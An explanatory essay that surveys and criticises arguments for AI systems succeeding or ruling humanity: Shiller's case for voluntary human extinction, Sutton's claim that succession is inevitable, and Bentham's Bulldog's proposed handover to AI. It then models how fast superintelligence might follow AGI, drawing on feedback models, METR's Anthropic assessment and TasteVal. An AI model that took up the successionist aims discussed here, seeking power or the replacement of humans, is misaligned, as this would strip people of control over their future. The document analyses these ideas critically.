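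An invitation-only event attracts people who already care about its subject. Faggella told Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who had come to argue that AI should remain a tool, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. If so, nobody can infer from that audience what people outside it think. Attending doesn't imply agreement either, as Carson's presence shows, and nor does appearing in Faggella's interview series on worthy successors. In *Emmett Shear*, Faggella introduces his guest, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, as one of the few public technology leaders who take AI alignment seriously, but a listener could not tell from the series title whether Shear wants humanity to have a successor.

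Anecdotes also don't show how common a view is. Suppose that AI labs employ 10,000 people and a reporter finds 20 who would accept human extinction. Those 20 could be the only ones, or the most talkative of 2,000. Reporting could exaggerate how common the view is, because reporters have little reason to quote an employee who said something ordinary. It could also understate it. Samuel had to agree not to name anyone except the keynote speakers, so some people with the view probably keep quiet about it. The reporting does establish that a few people who build advanced AI would accept the end of humanity. In polls of the public, most Americans reject even a world that AI runs for them.

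### Minds of any material

One argument starts from what makes a future worth having. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can), addresses it to utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the well-being of every creature that can feel. It has four steps:

1. A future is valuable because of the beings who live good lives in it.
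2. It makes no difference whether those beings are biological.
3. If AI wiped out humanity, AI systems could go on to build a civilisation of such beings.
4. So human extinction would not necessarily destroy most of the future's value.

The essay argues that an asteroid big enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to rebuild, whereas AI systems that killed everyone could spread across the galaxy. Utilitarians who want to delay AI for the sake of the distant future often treat these disasters as equivalent, and the essay argues that they are quietly favouring their own species. It does not recommend extinction, which it says would be terrible for the people alive then. But those people could also gain from faster progress, such as treatments for ageing. The essay suggests that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from AI below about 15% has good personal reasons to want AI sooner.

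The third step is the weakest, because AI systems may have no conscious experience. A machine might run factories and settle planets without feeling anything. If every member of the new civilisation were like that, a utilitarian should think it no better than the lifeless Earth that an asteroid would leave.

*The standard case for delaying AI* answers that many effective altruists can't easily dismiss the possibility of conscious AI, because they are functionalists, who believe that consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on its material. This is a fair criticism of those effective altruists, but it isn't evidence that functionalism is true. Even if it is, presumably only some computations produce experience, and an AI could outcompete people without performing any of them.

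Shiller argues more directly that artificial parts are getting better at doing what neurons do, and that if neurons control everything we do, a machine with the right artificial neurons would behave just as we do. We would then have as much reason to believe it has experiences as we have to believe other animals do. This is persuasive for a machine that copies the structure of a brain, but much less so for a language model, which might behave like a person because it learned from what people wrote.

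The essay also says that an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgement until we know more. But we are less uncertain about humans, since we already know that they feel. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI successors would feel anything, and that their civilisation would be worth one and a half times as much as ours if they did and nothing if they didn't. Its expected value would be three-quarters of ours.

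A successionist can answer that digital minds might vastly outnumber humans. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. Then even a small chance that digital minds can feel would mean they account for nearly all expected well-being. This is a serious reason to care how people treat digital minds, and perhaps to create them, but a weak reason to remove humans, who could create digital minds and go on living. Humans could also wait until somebody understands consciousness better. Kulveit, in the appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, warns that replacement might irreversibly destroy things of value that we don't yet understand.

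### The next step of evolution

Sutton divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, planets that could give rise to life, and now designed beings, which living things are creating. He told Patel that humans are "replicators" because they can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works. In his view, people who design an intelligence do understand it, so they can change it faster and in more ways, and the designed beings can design others. In *The future of AI*, Sutton concludes that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

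Sutton's contrast between design and replication is doubtful as a description of today's AI. Developers train a language model on huge amounts of data and can then copy it as often as they like, but they can explain only a little of what happens inside it. By Sutton's definition, the model is closer to a replicator than to a designed product.

The moral step is even more doubtful. Something isn't better just because it comes later in the history of the universe. Evolution favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, which is why it has produced parasites as well as parents who love their children. Other advocates of AI rule or replacement agree. Shiller argues that human lives are much worse than they could be because evolution selected for survival, not happiness. Bentham's Bulldog fears that, without deliberate moral reflection, the values that last will be the ones that spread best,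 whether or not they are good. Both therefore want people to decide what comes next instead of leaving it to evolution.

Sutton asks people to step outside the human perspective and take "the point of view of the universe". Samuel replies that the universe has no point of view. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. A successionist could accept this and say the future would be valuable to the AI systems living in it. That may be true if they can feel, but the argument would then depend on their experience rather than their place in cosmic history.

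### Happier lives

Shiller gives the most careful argument for replacement, and evolution plays no part in its conclusion. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds with any morally important feature they choose, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human afflictions such as ageing, cruelty and irrational desires.
3. It is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice changes who those generations are.
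4. If so, we also have a strong reason to benefit future generations greatly when the cost to us is comparatively small.
5. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they could support more well-being in artificial creatures than in humans.
6. So once such creatures are possible, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them.

The third step rests on a puzzle about future people. Burning less coal changes where people work and whom they meet, so different people will be alive in a century than if we had burned more. Those who would have lived in the hotter world cannot complain that our coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most people still think burning the coal would be wrong. If they are right, what matters must be how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller sees no good reason why we should have a duty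 not to lower the well-being of future generations but never a duty to raise it, including by having successors of a different kind.

His proposal is milder than its conclusion sounds. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would dwindle over generations as people chose to have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He says that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing" to do as a species, but he doesn't say that anyone would be wrong to have a baby. He would even let a few small human communities remain for the sake of diversity.

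Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle gives life meaning. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures exactly as much difficulty as is good for them, which is unlikely to be the amount humans happen to have. The second is that improving humans would be better. He thinks building new minds will probably be easier than repairing old ones, and improved humans would still need farmland. The third concerns diversity, and he replies that he expects artificial creatures to differ from each other far more than people do.

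He also invites readers to treat the argument as a test of its premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The fifth is a good candidate. Humans and artificial creatures might well compete for land on one crowded planet, but advocates of vast digital populations usually expect them to spread through space. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so artificial minds would lose at most one star in 100 billion if humans kept the Sun and its planets. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a similar bargain, in which humans control the solar system and a large share of other resources. The bargain depends on the AI systems keeping it, but systems that would break it are hardly the virtuous successors Shiller had in mind. If they would keep it, there is almost nothing to gain from human extinction.

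The fourth step assumes that the harm to us would be small. That would be true if the only harm were physical discomfort, but many people want grandchildren, or want humanity to continue for its own sake, as the participants in the research by Coleman and colleagues did. Shiller calls this attachment "understandable" but compares it to a bias in favour of one's own race or sex.

### Partiality to one's own kind

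Panickssery opposes replacing humanity with AI because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She agrees that a theory in which only biological humans have value would be hard to justify, but her opposition doesn't depend on one. She would not sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she sees no reason to agree to the same exchange for the whole species.

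She accepts very gradual change in humans, in which each generation comes from the last and approves of the next, much as ancestral apes evolved into humans. For contrast, she imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Even if the llamas were better than the chimpanzees in every way, the chimpanzees would still have had good reason to object.

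This reply is the hardest for successionists to overcome because it doesn't depend on a theory of what has value, so they cannot answer it by showing that AI systems would have more of what is valuable. They usually respond that the preference is itself a prejudice. *The standard case for delaying AI* suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in arguments against AI and seeing whether they still sound fair. One reader argued to Panickssery that a preference isn't legitimate just because biology produced it. He said that he too had hardwired preferences, including one for hurting people who oppose him, which he worked hard to suppress.

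The reader is right, but partiality doesn't need a biological defence. Most people think parents may favour their own children but may not steal another child's food to do it. Racism is wrong largely because it harms people who exist and have equal claims. An AI that nobody has built has no claims yet, so people who decline to build their own replacement take nothing from anyone. Shiller would disagree, since he thinks we have reason to create better lives as well as to improve existing ones. That view is contested, and even people who hold it rarely think that couples should give up their own children so that happier strangers can exist.

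Once conscious AI systems existed, partiality towards humans could still justify refusing to die out for them, but not refusing to treat them decently. People might also owe them a share of resources and some say in decisions. People should therefore decide how many such beings to make, and with what powers, before making them.

### Better judgement

Some successionists expect AI to be morally better than humans as well as happier. Bentham's Bulldog argues for a handover on this basis. Evolution did not select for moral goodness, whereas developers can aim for virtue directly. AI systems will also be more intelligent and able to make decisions fast enough to cope with an intelligence explosion. Every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so ours is probably making some too, perhaps in how it treats animals. Humans in charge of a much larger civilisation could make such mistakes on a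 far greater scale, for instance by mistreating digital minds.

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power to AI systems only after people had tested them on smaller decisions and had strong evidence that they were not scheming. The systems would also need to have stable preferences, be good at philosophy and remain open to changing their minds. The argument for accepting the remaining risk relies on two guesses: that a world run on a fair compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world people keep running much as they do now would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world. Together, these guesses imply that continued human control would lose more than 99% of the future's potential value. Someone who thinks a decent human future would be worth half as much as the best one has far less reason to accept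 the risk.

It would also be hard to check whether an AI was good at moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers, but they disagree about many of the questions the AI would have to settle. If it reached a conclusion that horrified everyone, people would not know whether it had understood something they had missed or made a mistake. Being convinced by the AI would not show that it was right because, as Kulveit warns in an appendix, an AI can become more persuasive without making any progress in ethics.

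Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to AI with representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide, but voters can remove their representatives. One proposed route to a handover is to give the vote to digital minds, which would eventually outnumber humans. A company that could copy an AI a billion times could then produce a majority before an election. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the danger of power grabs and proposes strict controls on who may create powerful AI. Humans would have to enforce those controls, at least at first, so the proposal needs human institutions to work well at the point when it would replace their judgement.

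### Children and their parents

Every generation loses control of the world to people it did not choose. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that replacement by AI would be similar, since one group of intelligent beings would die out and another would carry on civilisation. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. He asked the Wall Street Journal whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

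John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial offspring could also make our own lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after we die. This is a reason to create artificial offspring but not to replace human ones with them, because human children also outlive their parents.

Patel replied that kinship is not enough to reassure anyone. The Nazis were human, and people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they expected it to be Nazi. Handing power to a new generation is normally tolerable because children usually inherit a great deal from their parents. A child born anywhere will almost certainly feel pain, grow attached to other people and learn from them what counts as fair. Grandparents may dislike their grandchildren's politics, but the two generations share most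 of their basic concerns.

AI might lack these concerns. Successionists can answer, as the researcher at the New York symposium did, that AI systems learn from an enormous record of human thought. Today's chatbots do inherit something from that record, and can discuss fairness sensibly. But a system can learn to describe grief without grieving, and to predict what a kind person would write without being kind. Bentham's Bulldog adds that human values will change beyond recognition over long periods anyway. That is probably true, but people can argue with their children as those values change, a chance they would lose in a sudden transfer of power to AI.

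Parents have no off button for their grown children, but society can restrain any who do harm, through police, courts and other adults who are about as strong as they are. An AI far more capable than everyone else would have no equals to restrain it. Patel suggested that developers should do what good parents do, and teach AI to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without trying to plan its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said people can still give their children a good education.

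### "It will happen anyway"

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

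Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps, but the first and fourth are open to question. On the first, governments have agreed to restrict some weapons without forming a world government. On the fourth, the cleverest humans seldom hold the most power. The fourth step is more plausible if AI is as far ahead of humans in intelligence as humans are of chimpanzees, but it would still matter whether the AI wanted power and who controlled its computers.

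At a lecture in Singapore, Sutton suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create and that the result would be an "unalloyed good", according to *Experience beats knowledge* in NUS News. If he is right about the timing, people have decades to influence what kind of succession it is.

Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable wouldn't show that the outcome is good. Death is inevitable too, and doctors still treat their patients. Patel compared succession to the fall of the Russian tsar. Someone in Russia in the early 1900s could have been sure that change was needed and still have wanted to know what kind of change before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton himself told Patel that some forms of succession would be worse than others.

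Successionists can still make the narrower argument that if humans cannot keep control, they should try to leave the world to something worthwhile. Panickssery agrees that this would be worth doing if extinction were nearly inevitable, but she rejects choosing replacement when humanity could have survived. The two sides then disagree mostly about whether people can keep control.

### Who would have to agree

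Kulveit's appendix ends by objecting to every version of replacement on the grounds that nobody has agreed to it. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He adds that people alive today have no right to decide this for everyone who might live later.

Sutton and Shiller both reject force, but voluntary replacement would be very hard to complete. Suppose that 95% of the world's 8.2 billion people decided to have no children and the other 5%, about 410 million people, kept having them. If their population grew by 1% a year, it would be back to 8.2 billion in about 300 years. Extinction would require either nearly everyone in every generation to agree or someone to override those who refused. Shiller could accept the survivors as one of his small human communities, but only while they stayed small.

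A successionist might reply that humans rarely consent to the large changes that shape their lives. Nobody consents to being born, and Sutton points out that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons. He is right about the present, but people who already have too little control have no reason to give up the rest. Bentham's Bulldog argues that democratic participation may matter only because it leads to better decisions, and that the interests of vast numbers of digital minds could outweigh human votes. That would explain why consent might not be decisive, but humans would have to trust the AI's account of those interests.

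### Organised opposition

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is a coalition's statement in favour of keeping humans in charge of AI. Its unusually varied supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as groups that campaign on AI risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. Since the declaration concerns who is in charge, its supporters oppose handing control to AI as well as replacing humans with it.

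The successionists' critics disagree about what future they want. Samuel thinks that humanists have mostly responded by saying that certain traits make humans special and that humans should stay as they are, as in Pope Leo XIV's call to "remain profoundly human." She finds this inadequate because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed our diet, which changed the shape of our jaws. She wants a new humanism that helps people decide which changes to welcome and which to refuse, without accepting that a more impressive species would have a right to replace us. Some transhumanists at the symposium might have agreed with her about gene editing or brain implants, but the biologist sitting across from her would have been harder to persuade. He wanted AI to direct the merger of humans and machines, and expected only a select group of people to make it through.

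## Why superintelligence might follow quickly: the model and the measurements

Many people in the AI industry think superintelligence could follow soon after AGI, although Sutton expects superintelligent agents to take several decades. Their main argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

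Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine improves on the one before, as Good said it would, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion happens only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down.

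### The feedback model

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, the quantity that grows is the level of software, S. If S doubles, a lab needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Software grows at the rate g:

g = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace depends on effort. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

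The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S lowers the pace by 29% unless effort increases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as labs can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises with S. In the simplest case R equals S, and the formula becomes:

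g = k · S^(λ−β)

Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Suppose the first doubling of S takes 4 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before.

| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 0 | Same length | 4 months | 40 months |
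| −0.2 | 15% longer | 14 months | 81 months |

Ten doublings would make software 1,024 times as efficient. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. So if λ−β is 0.2, AI researchers would achieve somewhat more than seven years' worth of past progress in about two years. At −0.2, the same progress would take them nearly seven years, so Good's machine would hardly have sped up software progress.

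Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, and how much that number matters also depends on λ and β. If λ−β is 0.2, needing 20 doublings instead of ten lengthens the wait only from 23 to 29 months, because the later doublings are so short. If λ−β is −0.2, the wait grows from under seven years to almost 34 years.

When λ−β is 0.2, the formula implies that software becomes infinitely good after 31 months. This is impossible, so λ or β must change at some point, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback to vary over time. The formula is more useful for judging whether progress speeds up at first than for predicting where it ends.

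### Estimates near the dividing line

Researchers usually estimate r, the ratio of λ to β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They used historical data from three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9.

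All of these are above 1, but they allow quite different speeds. If β is 0.5, ten doublings take about 30 months with an r of 1.2 (λ = 0.6) and about 14 months with an r of 1.9 (λ = 0.95). According to the paper, the finding relies on limited data and a simplified model. The historical data come from a period when people did the research, and the returns from AI researchers might be better or worse as their numbers grow.

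### What could slow the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a lab's stock of chips stays the same, thousands of extra AI researchers may mostly wait for each other's experiments to finish. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. With a fixed stock of chips, research effort then grows only with the square root of S, and progress speeds up only if half of λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the fixed stock of chips lengthens the time needed for ten doublings from 30 months to 81.

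How serious this compute bottleneck is depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates this in two ways and gets opposite answers. In the baseline model, a lab can easily make up for scarce computing power with more research labour. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, it can hardly do so.

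Whitfill and Wu had limited data, especially on wages and on the computing power that labs use for research, so it is still unclear which of their models is right. If small experiments reliably predict what works in large AI models, better software reduces the computing power needed for each test, and the supply of chips limits progress less. If ideas have to be tested at full scale, and full scale keeps growing, better software can't make up for a shortage of chips.

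Labs can also choose their experiments better. A researcher who drops a hopeless idea after one test leaves more computing power for promising ones. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure this ability in language models, calls it a multiplier on computing power. It quotes the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which claims that without better-chosen experiments, progress would soon run into sharply diminishing returns.

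Some tasks may also stay slow because AI can't do them. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks instantly, people have to do the other 10%, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Even if every researcher moves to the remaining tasks, research can go at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli's model has a higher limit because it lets tasks partly substitute for each other. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli assumes, automating 90% of tasks allows up to about 370 times as much research output.

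The ceiling also rises whenever AI learns another task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* therefore concludes that hard tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. The evidence for this is indirect and would not support the conclusion if the last few tasks turned out to be much harder than the rest.

Training a large model also takes time. If each doubling had to take at least 3 months, ten doublings would take almost 32 months in the fastest row of the table, instead of 23. But a lab can put several improvements into one training run, and it can improve a finished model with further training or better tools. Training time therefore limits how often a lab can make a completely new model, but only loosely limits how fast its AI improves.

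The need for real-world data is a more serious obstacle to superintelligence than to faster AI research. Faulty code often fails within minutes, while a new drug can take years to test. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as improving training algorithms, from "broad" ones that matter across the economy, and they warn that only the narrow ones might accelerate. A machine that was superhuman at AI research but mediocre at running a hospital would not be an ASI. However, they also cite earlier work by Ho and others arguing that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, so a data shortage might never become severe.

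### Takeoff models since 2023

In 2023, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's compute-centric report, an early attempt to put many of these factors into one simulation. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Most of that period falls before AGI, so it differs from the gap between AGI and ASI.

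Davidson's own rough guess was that AGI would need about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of software) as AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. A simple calculation that assumed no help from AI gave a takeoff of eight years. Adding more realistic bottlenecks raised this to 12, and letting AI automate research and other work lowered it to five. When Davidson ran the simulation many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years.

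Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, though he said the gap was not his main focus. He reasoned that AGI would multiply research effort on software more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If λ is 0.6, ten times the effort quadruples the pace, so efficiency would double every three months and rise sixteenfold in a year. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of research and any further rise in effort. It is far from obvious that a sixteenfold gain would turn an AGI into a superintelligence, since Davidson thought the step up to AGI might take a 10,000-fold increase.

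Davidson later worked on the same problem with Daniel Eth at Forethought, a research organisation. Their 2025 model starts when AI has automated all AI research, so it does not cover the approach to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues cite it among studies estimating that software progress would slow down if it relied on a fixed number of human researchers. Any explosion in software progress would therefore have to come from AI adding to the research effort.

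Tadepalli, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per chip on tasks it has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If efficient AI can't do some essential task, research has to wait for humans to do it. Even AI that can do every task won't get enough research done with a fixed stock of chips if it is inefficient.

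Capability progress and efficiency progress each have their own r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, including 85% of those with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and none of those with the slowest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better data on it would reduce the uncertainty more than anything else. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training or experiments, which could prevent an explosion that the simulations allow.

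Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much the productivity of AI research rises with each point AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general scale of AI ability. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They think the figure has been rising, and do not rule out that it could pass 15% in the near future.

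In the AI Futures Project's model, the speed of takeoff after AI has automated coding depends heavily on how quickly AI gets better at "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and experiments and draw the right conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran the model 10,000 times in *TasteVal*, using assumptions that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, chose in August 2026. In 51% of the runs, improving taste was enough by itself to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. The median date for superintelligence was mid-2030.

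Tadepalli's 49% and the AI Futures Model's 51% describe different events in models with different assumptions, so their similarity doesn't show that the models agree. In both models, though, the event is about as likely to happen as not.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders mostly had to guess how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading lab. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to investigate this. They spent 11 weeks examining internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

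*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. They tentatively guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

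Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, the comparison period given in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio.

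That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

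METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check most of the strongest evidence. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable if the evidence describes how to make AI research faster, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where the models above are most uncertain. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

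The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

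In the feedback model, an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising as software improves. METR's finding of a doubled pace can't settle whether that will happen, because it compares only two periods. A lab that gives all its researchers a good assistant might double its pace once and then continue at the new speed. But an explosion would also have to pass through a stage like this, so the finding should make one seem more likely than before.

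Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds a reason to think the feedback is still getting stronger. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, and the number of human researchers is growing no faster than before, so AI must help researchers more and more to keep up the new pace. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. She calls this a "naive extrapolation", and it would fail if one of the bottlenecks proved serious.

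### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

If chips for experiments are the main bottleneck, AI could ease it by choosing experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, built TasteVal to measure this skill separately from coding. The AI being tested acts as a researcher, describing experiments and interpreting the results, while a second AI, the same in every test, writes and runs the code. A human expert can take the researcher's place under the same conditions.

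Jaffe and Sherburn used eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip, an NVIDIA H100. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. They then tested 20 AI models, with six attempts per task.

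The main measure is how much chip time each researcher needs to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that an AI reaches in 20, the AI gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, so it could typically reach the best expert attempt's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, is wide mainly because results varied widely between tasks. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

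Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Acceleration of this kind would weaken the compute bottleneck. But the models' final scores after the full 40 hours have doubled relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but don't get correspondingly further by the end. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, since each improvement on a task is harder to find than the last.

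TasteVal's tasks are also tidier than most research, because a quick, reliable score shows whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The strongest human researchers started by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck.

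None of the AI submissions the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. Most combined or adjusted known methods. This is weaker evidence that AI can't invent new methods than it seems, because the human experts didn't invent any either, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to do so. The result still leaves open whether the trend can continue once the known methods run out.

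TasteVal gives the researcher a problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose problems worth solving. Other evidence suggests that AI is weaker at this. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind in the concrete approaches. The test is demanding and slightly unfair, since a good idea that nobody published would count against the model.

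### Why gains in research shrink on the way to better AI

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

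People also save time on work that matters less. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but respondents said the tools raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. For example, someone who can make a chart in five minutes instead of an hour may make 12 charts when they need only one.

More of the gain is lost in turning extra research into better AI. The next table traces two improvements through a simple example. In the example, coding takes half of a researcher's time, labour and experiments matter equally for software progress, software and training compute contribute equally to overall progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate.

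| Improvement | Researcher's output | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding becomes 10 times as fast | 1.8 times | 1.35 times | 1.2 times |
| Each experiment becomes 2.3 times as useful | No change | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Both | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |

Coding is half of a researcher's work, so making it ten times faster saves only 45% of their time and increases their output by a factor of 1.8. Labour is one of two equally important inputs to software progress, which therefore speeds up by the square root of 1.8, or a factor of about 1.35. Because software provides only half of overall progress, AI improves just 1.2 times as fast as before.

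Cotra runs a similar calculation backwards. If AI has doubled overall progress and training compute is growing at the same rate as before, software must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' labour must speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's result, she gets four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten because ideas have been getting harder to find, which would mean researchers doing the equivalent of ten days' work each day.

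Anthropic employees informally report a similar figure, about 12 times. But people often overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold gain from Claude very unlikely. By its definition, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but could fit four hours of work into every hour.

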